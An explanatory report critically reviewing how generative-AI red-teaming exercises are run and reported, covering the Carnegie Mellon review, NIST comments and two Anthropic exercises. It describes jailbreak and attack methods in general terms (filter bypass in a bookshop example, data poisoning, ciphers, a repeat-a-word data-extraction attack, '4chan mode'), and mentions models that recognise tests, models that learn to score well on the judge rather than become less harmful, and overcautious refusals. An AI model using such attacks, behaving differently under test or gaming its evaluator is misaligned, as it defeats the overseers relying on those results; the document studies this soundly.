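# Critical reviews of generative AI red-teaming: how the exercises are run and reported

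## What red-teaming of generative AI is, and why people review it

Red-teaming is the adversarial testing of an AI system to find harmful behaviour, flaws or weak safeguards before somebody else finds them. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. In most red-teaming of these systems, a tester writes requests, called prompts, to try to get the system to do something its developer does not want, and a judge decides which of the replies are bad. An exercise is one round of this testing, with a target, testers, instructions and an end. External red-teaming brings in people who do not work for the developer, usually at its invitation and on its terms. In automated red-teaming, a language model or a search algorithm writes the prompts.

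People disagree about what red-teaming generative AI should include, partly because AI developers took the term from soldiers and computer security specialists, who meant different things by it.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red-teaming back to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for the Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the US military's formal use of the term "red team" to the 1960s, when a red team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States. The red team tested American planners' assumptions, rather than a machine, by thinking as the opponent would.

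This older sense is still in use. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red team units, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to argue against proposed plans. This kind of red-teaming can begin before anything is built.

Computer security gave the term a more technical meaning. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the National Security Agency had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified computer systems in the 1980s. Security practitioners distinguish this from a penetration test, in which experts look for holes in a system and try to get in through them. A red team models an adversary and maps "the space of vulnerabilities from a threat lens", a phrase quoted by Feffer and colleagues. At a bank, a penetration tester might find an unpatched server, while a red team might consider how a thief would try to move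 money and conclude that the easiest way is to call the help desk.

Feffer and colleagues also cite a warning from two security researchers, Wood and Duggan, that red-teaming "is not an audit". Organisations that treat it as one may learn less about their vulnerabilities, presumably because people who expect to be judged have a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses.

When the chatbot ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" unless they had a military or security background. Less than a year later DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted what Majumdar and colleagues describe as the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. As the practice moved from security to AI, success became harder to judge. A security tester who opens a locked file has plainly succeeded, but a tester who gets a chatbot to write a cruel joke has succeeded only if somebody decides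 the joke is harmful, and reasonable people will disagree about that. The scope also narrowed. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI companies mostly test a finished model by itself and neglect the software, users and organisation around it, where many failures begin. They think a red team should already be at work when a company is deciding whether it needs an AI system at all.

### A definition with a lot of room in it

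The best-known official definition of AI red-teaming comes from President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* on artificial intelligence, dated 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order describes it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often done under controlled conditions and together with the system's developers. Dedicated teams "most often" do this work, using adversarial methods to find flaws such as discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse.

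The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group, pointed out that under the order's hedged wording, the testing need not involve an attack. Security professionals usually use "red-teaming" more narrowly, to mean imitating a real attacker. Under the order, the term could cover almost any organised test of an AI system, including tests of whether it works as intended.

Still, the order relied heavily on the term "red-teaming". It gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, 270 days to produce guidelines for red-teaming. It also told the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful models to report their red-teaming results to the federal government. Until the guidelines existed, companies had to include any results on a short list of dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities,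 and models that copy themselves. The provision did not require companies to publish anything.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). CIO Dive has since reported that a newer Trump order sets up a voluntary review process for companies' AI models. The revoked order's definition is still in use, and Majumdar and colleagues give nearly the same wording as their working definition.

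Feffer and colleagues listed questions that the definition leaves each company to answer for itself: which harms red-teaming can and should catch, who besides the developer should take part and with what resources, how to document and report the findings, and whether red-teaming is enough on its own to establish that a system is safe. Two companies can therefore both say truthfully that they red-teamed a model, even if one paid forty specialists for six months and the other had its interns insult the chatbot for an afternoon.

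The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that the order also left out independent researchers, who test systems without an invitation. US law gives some protection to people who probe software for security holes in good faith, but it was unclear whether that protection also covered people who try to make a chatbot produce discriminatory text.

### Who does the attacking

Feffer and colleagues examined exercises in which the teams were chosen experts, crowds, or language models. The choice of team greatly affects what it can find.

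Experts come from fields such as national security, healthcare and law, and may be employees or outsiders. A biologist might question a model for days to judge whether its answers would help a terrorist group develop a biological weapon. Experts tend to get plenty of time and computing power. Sometimes they also get a version of the model without its safeguards, which lets them find out what the model can produce as well as what it normally refuses. The weakness of this approach is that the company's choice of experts also determines, perhaps unintentionally, which harms they will recognise.

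A crowd is a group of workers from an online platform or visitors to a live event. A typical task is to get a chatbot to write something offensive or reveal personal information in a session of thirty to fifty minutes. Crowds in principle bring more variety than a small panel of specialists, but time limits reduce that variety in practice. Some harmful outputs are much easier to produce than others, and Feffer and colleagues found that people short of time kept returning to whatever worked. Harms that take patience or specialist knowledge to bring out may go entirely untested.

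Language models can also attack other language models. In work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, one model wrote test questions for another, and a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, picked out the offensive replies. This produces more attacks than any group of people could write, limited mainly by computing power and access to the model's inner workings. But the classifier learns what counts as offensive from an existing collection of conversations, so it will miss kinds of offence that the collection does not contain, however many questions the attacking model writes.

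### The basic terms, in a bookshop

An invented example makes the remaining terms easier to follow. Suppose a bookshop's website has a chatbot that recommends detective novels, and its only rule is never to reveal who committed the crime.

The shop first needs a threat model, a description of who might cause what harm, and with what access and resources. Here the threat is a customer with a web browser and a free evening who wants to know the murderer's name. A rival bookseller with a stolen copy of the model would require a different threat model and different tests.

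Safeguards are measures that stop a model from producing or acting on harmful content. This chatbot has two. Its developer has trained it to refuse direct questions about endings, and a filter checks each reply against a list of culprits before the customer sees it.

Now the testers start. One of them claims to have finished the book and asks the chatbot to confirm that she understood the last chapter. Another asks for the murderer's name spelled backwards, on the theory that the filter only knows it forwards. Between them they make 200 attempts, ten on each of twenty novels, and the judge counts 30 of the replies as spoilers. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that a judge counts as having produced the harmful output:

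30 / 200 = 15%

The judge can be a person or a program, and the success rate depends heavily on the rule the judge applies. If another 16 replies contain only hints, such as a suggestion to keep an eye on the gardener, counting them raises the rate to 46 / 200, or 23%, even though the chatbot's replies are the same. The rate also depends on the unit of counting. If the 30 clear spoilers fall on 12 of the 20 novels, the attacks succeed in 15% of attempts but spoil 60% of the novels.

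*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) adds that the attack success rate describes a single session and may change when someone repeats the test. It also warns, using the example of a banking chatbot, that the prompts have to fit the application. Adding a hundred questions about pruning roses to the bookshop's test would make the attack success rate very low but provide no information about spoilers.

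Risk coverage is the range of possible harms that an exercise tested for. The bookshop's coverage is narrow because nobody checked whether the chatbot insults customers or recommends a gruesome thriller to a nine-year-old.

Finally, a system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing. Some developers call it a model card or a model report. The bookshop's supplier could use it to report the 200 attempts, the twenty novels, the judge's rule on hints and the resulting 15%. If the supplier wrote only that it had red-teamed the chatbot extensively for spoilers, that would be true, but readers couldn't tell whether the exercise had been any good.

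### Who relies on the results

Developers use evidence from red-teaming to decide how to release systems that could do serious harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Red-teaming is one part of such testing. People at the companies seem to want more of it, although it is easier to agree that outsiders should do it than to agree on what they may see and publish. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey of staff at leading AI laboratories in which 98% of respondents agreed, somewhat or strongly, that laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models.

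Governments also rely on red-teaming. Most AI risk management is still voluntary, according to Bengio and colleagues, but a few jurisdictions have started to require some practices by law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to do adversarial testing.

Buyers also depend on what developers disclose about their red-teaming. A hospital that builds a patient service on another company's model can rarely repeat the developer's tests. Feffer and colleagues argue that developers should at least name the harms their testers looked for and the significant ones they knowingly left out, so that a buyer can judge whether the testing is relevant to its own use. The hospital would learn very little about the risk of wrong drug doses from an exercise that tested for bomb-making instructions.

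Regulators and buyers both depend on an exercise they did not watch. The developer, which wants to sell the product, usually chose the testers, the target and the time limit, and then wrote the public account of the findings. Feffer and colleagues suspect that an internal team may never recommend something as drastic as blocking a release, while an external team might recommend it but would lack the power to enforce it. These concerns are a good reason for someone other than the developer to check how the exercise went, though they don't show that any particular result is wrong.

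Good faith is not enough either, because the testing itself has become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Wood and Duggan's warning applies here because a method for thinking like an enemy now has to serve as evidence that a product is fit to release, which is very close to the job of an audit.

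Some reviews of red-teaming cover attack techniques and others cover how the exercises are conducted, and their titles are confusingly similar. Srivastava and colleagues, who work at the IT company Infosys, reviewed techniques, surveying the methods, datasets and benchmarks in research on automated red-teaming. In the bookshop example, a reviewer of techniques would ask whether spelling names backwards works better than pretending to have read the book. A reviewer of conduct would ask why the testers tried only twenty novels, who decided that hints don't count, what the supplier told the public, and whether anybody repaired the filter afterwards. Feffer and colleagues ask such questions about real exercises, including whether red-teaming has become security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. There are far fewer reviews of conduct than of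 techniques, and the rest of this report is about reviews of conduct.

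## The 2024 Carnegie Mellon review of six exercises and 104 papers

The Carnegie Mellon review, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, draws on public accounts of six exercises, 104 research papers, and the comments on red-teaming that companies, campaign groups and private citizens sent to NIST. Feffer and colleagues concluded that red-teaming is worth doing, but that presenting it as a remedy for every risk comes close to security theater.

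The reviewers asked the same five groups of questions about every exercise. One group covered what the organisers meant by red-teaming and what would have counted as success. Three others covered the model (which version, at what stage, and how much of its inner workings the testers could see), the threat model and the risks it left out, and the testers and their resources. The last group covered what happened afterwards, including what the organisers published, what they fixed, and what other tests the model went through.

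Feffer and colleagues found the six exercises by searching for reports and news stories. They say the six do not represent everything companies do, since companies disclose too little for anyone to draw a representative sample. Two of the authors separately reviewed notes on the exercises and the papers and picked out recurring themes. This is a normal method for such material, but it relies on the judgement of two colleagues on the same project, and they give no figure for how often they agreed. Readers can still identify exactly where they disagree, because the notes are in a public spreadsheet and an appendix lists the category chosen for every paper.

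### The six exercises

Feffer and colleagues describe the exercises theme by theme. Arranged by exercise, the main facts look like this:

| Model | Organiser | Who attacked | Rounds | Harmful examples public at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | A language model | One | Some |
| Claude 1 | Anthropic | Crowdworkers | One | A dataset of 38,961 attacks |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | Experts, on national security | One | None |
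| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Experts | Several | Some |
| Bing Chat | Microsoft | Experts | Several | None |
| Various | DEF CON | Conference visitors | One | None |

The organisers had different goals. Anthropic's experts looked into risks to national security, while visitors to DEF CON competed for points in twenty kinds of challenge. More often, testers just had to find something "harmful" or "offensive". Developers gave such broad instructions because they could not list in advance everything that might go wrong, and they hoped that different people would try different things. Crowds of testers in a hurry sometimes did not. Microsoft called some of the early work on Bing Chat, its search chatbot, red-teaming, but the testers were mainly experimenting to learn what the underlying model could do rather than attacking it.

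Four of the exercises had a single round. OpenAI and Microsoft ran several, and used the early results to decide what to test next. Multiple rounds also let testers attack a model again after a repair, which is the simplest way to learn whether the repair worked. OpenAI's testers could also use early versions of GPT-4 both with and without safeguards. Feffer and colleagues thought this worked well because the testers could see how much harder each safeguard made an attack.

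Participants in the crowd exercises spent about thirty to fifty minutes on a task, and visitors to DEF CON could do only one task each. In two of the expert exercises, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, red-teaming lasted six to seven months before release. These figures are hard to compare because six months may include a great deal of work or very little. The total cost would be more informative, but none of the organisers gave it. Anthropic reported what it paid its crowdworkers per hour, but nobody reported the cost of the experts or the computing. Feffer and colleagues see little reason for this secrecy. Knowing the price would not help an attacker, but it could help a university or a charity work out whether it could afford such an exercise.

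OpenAI recruited most of its GPT-4 experts from universities and AI companies, so the risks that worry academics and AI staff probably got more attention than others. No organiser tried giving a crowd open-ended instructions and plenty of time. Feffer and colleagues think this might produce more varied findings, although specialists would need to judge them.

The organisers of three of the six exercises published examples of the harmful behaviour. Anthropic released its crowdworkers' attacks as a full dataset, while OpenAI and DeepMind published a selection. The other organisers withheld the details as too sensitive, either because the model was already in public use or because the subject was national security. Feffer and colleagues accept that publishing everything might inspire attackers or overwhelm readers with data.

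All six exercises exposed problems, and the developers made or proposed changes in response, but readers often could not tell whether the changes had solved anything. DeepMind gave the most detail. Its researchers explained how a developer could penalise Gopher's bad replies during training, or train the attacking model and the target against each other so that both improve. They also suggested unlikelihood training, which makes particular outputs less probable, but had not tested it.

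Anthropic's crowdworker exercise did compare safeguards. The two that made attacks most difficult were reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of replies guide the model's training, and rejection sampling, in which the model drafts several replies and the user sees only the one that scores best.

### No model held back

None of the six exercises led to a decision against releasing the model. The way Feffer and colleagues chose their cases nearly guaranteed this result, so it doesn't show that developers ignore their red teams. Companies write system cards for models that they release, and reporters mostly cover products that people can use. If a developer had dropped a model after poor red-teaming results, there would probably have been no system card or news story, and the exercise would not have entered the sample. The models tested at DEF CON were already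 available to the public, so that exercise could not have prevented their release.

A better test would be whether a developer says beforehand which findings would stop a release. Fortune's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024) reports that Anthropic suggested a similar policy in June 2024, asking AI companies to clearly tie the development and release of new models to red-teaming results.

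The review found that red-teaming in all six cases revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Those methods included the Perspective API, a program that scores how toxic a text is, as well as question-and-answer tests and human ratings of helpfulness and honesty. Such tests can measure a known problem across thousands of replies, but they cannot look for problems their designers did not anticipate, whereas a human tester can notice something odd and follow it up.

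Selection matters here too. An exercise that finds nothing is less likely to make the news, so six successes out of six do not give a success rate for red-teaming in general. They do show that red-teaming can add something to a developer's existing tests, and Feffer and colleagues recommend using it alongside them.

Feffer and colleagues relied on public documents, and this limits some of their conclusions much more than others. Their finding that nobody disclosed full costs is well supported, because they could check what was disclosed. Their conclusion that red-teaming is ill-structured is less certain, because a company may have had a forty-page test plan and published two paragraphs about it. For the published version, they added a concession to the abstract that companies may be applying red-teaming effectively behind closed doors.

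The sample is also small and becoming dated. With six cases, "half" means three, and one more exercise from a company that disclosed more would have changed the proportion. The public documents end in early 2024, so they are good evidence of how developers reported red-teaming when the practice was new, but they don't cover what the same companies have done since.

### How the 104 papers divide

Feffer and colleagues then searched preprint servers and academic databases for "red-teaming" and "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards), and followed up some of the works cited in the papers they found. They sorted the resulting 104 papers by approach and by the kind of risk they examined.

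The reviewers called an approach "brute force" when people write the prompts and read the replies themselves. These people could be the researchers, a company's own auditors, hired crowdworkers, or contestants in a prompt-hacking competition. In "brute force + AI", a language model helps by writing test prompts or finding errors in the replies. In one such study, researchers tested a language model they were considering for a virtual museum guide.

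In an "algorithmic search", a program starts with one prompt and keeps changing it until the system fails. With the bookshop chatbot, the program would reword a question about the murderer until a name got past the filter. A "targeted attack" is aimed at a particular part of the system. An attacker might poison the training data, alter a picture in ways people cannot see, or write in a cipher or a rare language that the developer's safety training hardly covered.

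Feffer and colleagues coined two terms for kinds of risk. A "dissentive" risk is one whose definition and seriousness people may disagree about. Their examples include hate speech, bloody pictures and answers to the question "how to build a bomb?" A "consentive" risk is one that people agree about and can judge without context, and a properly functioning AI system should never produce the content. Their examples are leaks of private information or training data, code with security holes, and material for phishing, in which a fraudster poses as somebody trustworthy to steal passwords.

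| Risk | Brute force | Brute force + AI | Algorithmic search | Targeted attack | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissentive | 15 | 23 | 12 | 19 | 69 |
| Consentive | 4 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 19 |
| Both | 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Neither | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All papers | 20 | 42 | 14 | 28 | 104 |

About two thirds of the papers (69 of 104) dealt only with dissentive risks, and fewer than a fifth (19) only with consentive ones. The share dealing only with dissentive risks was 55% among papers on brute force with AI, but 86% (12 of 14) among those on algorithmic search. This may be because a search program needs an easy way to check whether it has succeeded, and it is very easy to check whether the model refused a shocking request.

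Feffer and colleagues conclude from the table that researchers have used many different approaches and "have all described them as red-teaming". The table does show a variety of approaches, but it cannot support the claim that all the researchers called them red-teaming. The reviewers found some of the papers by searching for "jailbreak" and included them because they judged the techniques "similar in spirit" to red-teaming. Others are about defence. One describes SmoothLLM, a method that makes small changes to a prompt and checks whether the model's answer changes drastically, which would suggest that the prompt was a jailbreak. The 104 papers also include those on two of the six exercises, Gopher and Claude 1, so the two halves of the review overlap slightly.

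More worryingly, the papers disagree about what the attacker can do. DeepMind's researchers assumed an attacker who can only send prompts to the model, while other researchers assumed one who can tamper with the training data. A model that withstands years of prompts from users might still fail if someone has poisoned its training data. Saying that a model "passed red-teaming" therefore means little unless the developer describes the attacker the testers assumed.

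Feffer and colleagues also looked at whether the academic attacks led to repairs. They found that developers' public responses were mostly muted, and that most of the weaknesses researchers reported to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic remained. In one exception, a group led by Milad Nasr found that ChatGPT would eventually reveal pieces of its training data when asked to repeat a word forever. The group notified OpenAI and published its paper 90 days later. OpenAI made the attack less likely to work and forbade it in the terms of use only after the paper was published. One case cannot show that publicity caused the repair, but it is a reason to doubt that private notice is always enough.

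### Does the line between dissentive and consentive risks hold?

Feffer and colleagues use this distinction to argue that researchers have spent "undue effort" on content that may be acceptable in some contexts. In an earlier version, they called the two categories "subjective" and "objective" risk. They renamed them in the published version and warned that real risks lie on a spectrum between the two.

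The distinction first becomes hard to apply on the consentive side, which the review defines as output that a working AI system should never produce. A computer security teacher might ask a chatbot for a short program with a vulnerability for students to find. Companies send their own staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks, and might ask a chatbot to write them. Both requests fit the review's definition, but most people would see nothing wrong with them. Reciting training data can also be harmless or harmful depending on the context, since somebody's home address is a serious leak but a nursery rhyme is what the user asked for.

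Bomb-making raises the opposite problem. Feffer and colleagues count it as dissentive, pointing out that related information is on Wikipedia and in popular fiction such as *The Martian*. That label is fair for a general account of how explosives work. But if a chatbot gave a tested recipe with quantities to someone who had just threatened his neighbours, hardly anyone would dispute that the reply was harmful. Which category a reply belongs in depends on how detailed it is and who is asking, as well as on the topic.

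The appendix shows how hard the papers were to sort. The consentive category seems to include both harms that everyone condemns and errors that everyone can recognise. One of its papers studies image generators whose pictures do not match the prompt. People would readily agree that a picture of two cats is wrong if the user asked for three, but the error poses little danger. The category also includes a benchmark that checks whether chatbots obey simple rules.

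One of the 69 dissentive papers introduces XSTest, a set of harmless questions that overcautious models refuse to answer. Feffer and colleagues cite XSTest to show the drawback of worrying too much about dissentive risks, giving the example of a model that would not say where to buy a can of Coke. However, their totals still count the paper toward the excess of dissentive papers.

A footnote in the review further weakens the argument about wasted effort. Feffer and colleagues explain that asking how to build a bomb is a standard test question. Developers have said that their models should refuse it, so an attack that gets an answer shows that the safeguard is brittle, even if the researchers don't find the answer itself alarming. If many of the 69 papers work this way, they are studies of weak safeguards, and their findings may carry over to more serious content.

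So the count of 69 papers describes reasonably well the content that researchers tried to produce, but it is poor evidence of where their effort should have gone. More usefully, the two papers in the "neither" row argue that the risks need defining from scratch for each system, and that testers should justify the definition before they start. For the bookshop, this would mean deciding whether hints count as spoilers before anyone calculates an attack success rate.

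### What companies and campaigners told NIST

In December 2023, NIST published a notice in the Federal Register asking the public for advice on the guidelines that Biden's order required. Replies could be up to 25 pages long. NIST lists 242 submissions, most dated 2 February 2024. Feffer and colleagues analysed comments from this collection to see whether the people involved in red-teaming had the same concerns as they did.

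Private individuals and civil society groups were the most common senders. Many individuals wrote short, angry notes about companies that train AI on artists' work without permission, and several small companies advertised their products. The review mistakenly lists the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Federation of Independent Business, both private groups that lobby for business, as government agencies.

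There was wide agreement that NIST should define red-teaming. Google objected that people use the term as a catch-all for AI safety testing, which it called "confusing and potentially counter-productive". CCIA (2024), a trade association of computer and communications companies, commented that red-teaming "is not even a single technique in the AI space". Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offered a definition under which red-teaming prompts look like ordinary language. Taken literally, this definition would exclude attacks that add a string of machine-generated gibberish to a request, and some of the 104 papers are about such attacks.

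Several commenters, including OpenAI and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, also asked NIST to separate testing a model from testing a whole system. A system includes the filters, the user interface and everything else around the model. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) gives the example of GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that contained no new model. OpenAI red-teamed them anyway because they gave users new ways to interact with the existing model. Feffer and colleagues admit that their review is mainly about models.

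The agreement did not extend to outside testers. Future of Life Institute (2024), a campaign group, wanted external red-teaming to be compulsory for dual-use foundation models, the order's term for powerful general-purpose models that could threaten security. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that outside testers get enough access, independence, expertise and resources to do the work properly. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, wanted red teams to resemble the people expected to use the product.

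Companies were more cautious. To control costs, Intel suggested starting with technical experts and professional red-teamers and bringing in specialists from other fields as needed. Google wanted "flexible" guidelines and proposed that NIST require or recommend external red-teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible". Feffer and colleagues write that many technology companies "deflected their responsibilities" on this point, and they criticize Google for not explaining how to assess feasibility.

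The complaint about feasibility is justified, because a developer could use an undefined exception to refuse almost any outsider. The broader charge is less fair to Google, which had practical reasons for its caution. It pointed to legal and technical limits on testing in sensitive areas, and a tester who succeeds in generating some kinds of content may be committing a crime. Google also appears to use outside testers, so its objection was mostly to being told when to do so. A company report in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, evidently Google's because it mentions the company's work on the game-playing program AlphaGo, describes external red-teaming through live hacking events such as DEF CON, research grants, and rewards for people who find vulnerabilities.

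OpenAI's comment differed noticeably from Google's, so the comments do not divide neatly into industry and everyone else. OpenAI used "red-teaming" mainly to mean work with outside experts, whom it selects partly for having no conflicts of interest, and said it publishes the key findings in system cards. It also told NIST that red-teaming alone is "not a sufficient risk measurement exercise", because it does not show how likely or how severe a harm is, a view close to that of Feffer and colleagues. However, OpenAI chooses both the experts and the findings that count as key.

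The other point of dispute was publication. Google asked NIST to follow the computer security practice of giving developers time to fix a flaw before anybody reports it. It also said that many of the vulnerabilities found by red-teaming "need not be published" unless users have to act on them, or unless someone has maliciously exploited them and affected users or customers. Fortune describes the same trade-off in the wider debate, where shared findings help people understand the models but some worry that they also help attackers.

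Google's rule makes sense for ordinary software, where users often have to install an update. But a chatbot's developer usually runs it on its own computers and repairs it there, so users have nothing to install. The public would generally hear about the flaws the rule covers only after somebody had abused one, and only if the victims were users or customers. A woman whose face appears in a faked photograph may be neither. A hospital that wants to build on the model would also learn nothing about flaws that testers had found and the developer had quietly fixed or left alone.

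A sensible compromise would be to withhold the attack for a time but disclose its subject. A developer can keep a working prompt secret for months and still report that its testers looked for wrong drug doses, found some, and tested again after a repair. Feffer and colleagues ask for roughly this level of detail, and Google's argument about helping attackers applies much less to it. Their acknowledgements list funders on more than one side of the dispute, including Google Research, Microsoft Research and Mozilla.

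NIST released a first public draft of guidance on managing misuse risk on 26 July 2024, the 270-day deadline set by Biden's order.

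## Two Anthropic exercises, one published and one withheld

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran two red-teaming exercises within two years and made opposite choices about what to publish. In August 2022 it released nearly 39,000 attacks that crowdworkers had made on its chatbots. In July 2023 it announced that experts had tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, but it published none of their questions, results or scores. It has since published more about its biological testing.

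### The crowdworkers of 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that Anthropic collected from 324 crowdworkers in the United States between November 2021 and June 2022. Anthropic found 307 of the workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small online jobs, and 17 through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a task of five conversations. Ganguli and colleagues report that these workers could finish at least two tasks an hour, and so earned at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour.

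Anthropic instructed workers to "make the AI behave badly". It suggested some topics, asked them to be creative, discouraged obvious profanity, and had them write a short plan before each attack. It did not define "harmful".

Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Seeing two replies gave the worker twice as many chances to catch a bad one. Anthropic used thousands of these comparisons to train a preference model, a program that scores how harmless a reply is. At the end of each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

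The Carnegie Mellon review lists this exercise under Claude 1, but the workers attacked twelve research models, assigned at random. The models came in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and four types. The first type was a plain language model, and the second was a model given fourteen sample conversations with a well-behaved assistant. Of the other two, one used rejection sampling and the other used reinforcement learning from human feedback, both of which rely on the preference model.

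The sample conversations made no clear difference, which surprised the researchers because earlier tests had suggested they helped. Rejection sampling made models the hardest to attack, although the researchers thought this was partly because those models dodged questions. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, which is the paper's best-known result.

That result holds on only one of the two measures, the harmlessness scores. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Anthropic had trained these models to get high scores from the same preference model that produced the harmlessness scores. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models learning to score well rather than becoming less harmful.

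### How far the raters agreed

Self-ratings are a weak measure too, since attackers are marking their own work. Ganguli and colleagues had three other people read each of 1,000 conversations and rate them on the same scale. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

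A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.32 between the attacker and the three reviewers on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when ratings of 3 and 4 counted as success and everything else as failure, and to 0.55 when the researchers also left out the attacker's rating.

If two raters each call 35% of attacks successful, which is about the share that the workers claimed, a kappa of 0.49 means they disagree on nearly one conversation in four. Random labels in those proportions would match 54.5% of the time (0.35² + 0.65²), while a kappa of 0.49 corresponds to about 77% agreement.

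Some of this disagreement is a difference in taste, and some is probably ignorance. Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether a worker who asked for bomb-making instructions could tell if the answer would work. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that, in a different set of ratings, people gave prompts with the same meaning but different wording harm ratings up to 100 points apart. If crowdworkers judge this way, even high agreement would not prove that they had assessed the danger, because they might all be reacting to the same alarming word.

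### What an outsider can check

Anthropic published each transcript with the model's size and type, the worker's plan and rating, the harmlessness score, and an anonymous number for the worker, so anyone can count how many attacks each worker made. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, or more than 600 each, while the other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30. Ganguli and colleagues tested whether these differences between workers had distorted their comparison of the models and found that the main results held, and others can use the dataset to repeat the test.

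The cost can also be partly checked. According to an appendix, the crowdworkers were paid at least $60,000, and the total with engineering and computing was at least ten times that, so their pay was a small part of it. The dataset contains about 7,800 tasks' worth of conversations, which at $7.50 to $9.50 a task comes to between $58,000 and $74,000, consistent with the appendix's figure for pay.

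Readers can also find and question small discrepancies. The workers' anonymous ID numbers run from 0 to 318, which makes 319 people rather than 324, though the difference probably doesn't matter.

Other researchers have used the attacks. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) uses them to compare categories of threat, and *IterAlign* (2024) uses them, along with two sets of harmful questions, in experiments on aligning language models. However, Anthropic did not release the preference model, so outsiders cannot recalculate the published harmlessness scores, on which the best-known result in Anthropic's paper depends.

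### What publication did not cure

Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so it rewards speed. Some workers reused the template "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", changing X and Y each time. The dataset therefore contains far fewer than 38,961 different ideas.

In the 1,000 conversations that reviewers labelled by topic, the most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying. These results only partly fit the Carnegie Mellon finding that crowds return to the easiest harms to produce. Attempts to get offensive language seemed to succeed less often than requests for advice on violence, and among the common topics, lying and cheating succeeded relatively often. Many workers apparently preferred attacks that were quick to write over those most likely to work, which makes sense if they were paid for finished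 conversations.

The risk coverage had gaps too. Anthropic had trained the models partly on computer code, but the researchers saw no attacks that asked for malicious programs. They had left code out of the instructions to allow room for creativity. Anthropic's own staff also got offensive replies by asking a model to enter "4chan mode", named after a notoriously abusive internet forum, but the crowdworkers' attacks included nothing of this type. Ganguli and colleagues reported both gaps, which a larger public dataset would not have filled.

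### The biosecurity experts of 2023

Anthropic's public account of its biological exercise is much shorter and consists mainly of *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), a blog post dated 26 July. Over six months, the company spent more than 150 hours with "top biosecurity experts" testing whether its model would give out harmful biological information. The experts used the model through a secure connection that lacked the monitoring and enforcement tools Anthropic applied to the public version.

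They began with a threat model much more careful than the crowdworkers' instructions. They asked what information was dangerous, how somebody would combine it to do harm, and how accurate and frequent the answers would have to be. A single alarming reply mattered little, because an attacker would usually need many correct pieces of information.

The 150 hours work out at only about six hours a week. At two tasks an hour, the crowdworkers may have spent up to 3,900 hours. An hour with a virologist is hardly equivalent to an hour with a crowdworker, though, and Anthropic did not say how many experts it had consulted.

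Anthropic reported that its model gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, rarely in most areas and more often in others. It concluded that models without safeguards could help a bad actor work faster than with the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small at the time but could become a real danger within two to three years. It also said that changes in training "meaningfully reduce harmful outputs" and that filters made it harder to collect the many pieces an attacker would need. Both measures were already in use in the public model. Anthropic gave no figures for any of these findings, so readers can't tell how large the reduction in harmful outputs was.

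The comparison with the internet is the weakest claim. Anthropic listed as future research an experiment to measure how much models speed up harmful work compared with a search engine, so the 2023 conclusion seems to have rested mainly on the experts' judgement.

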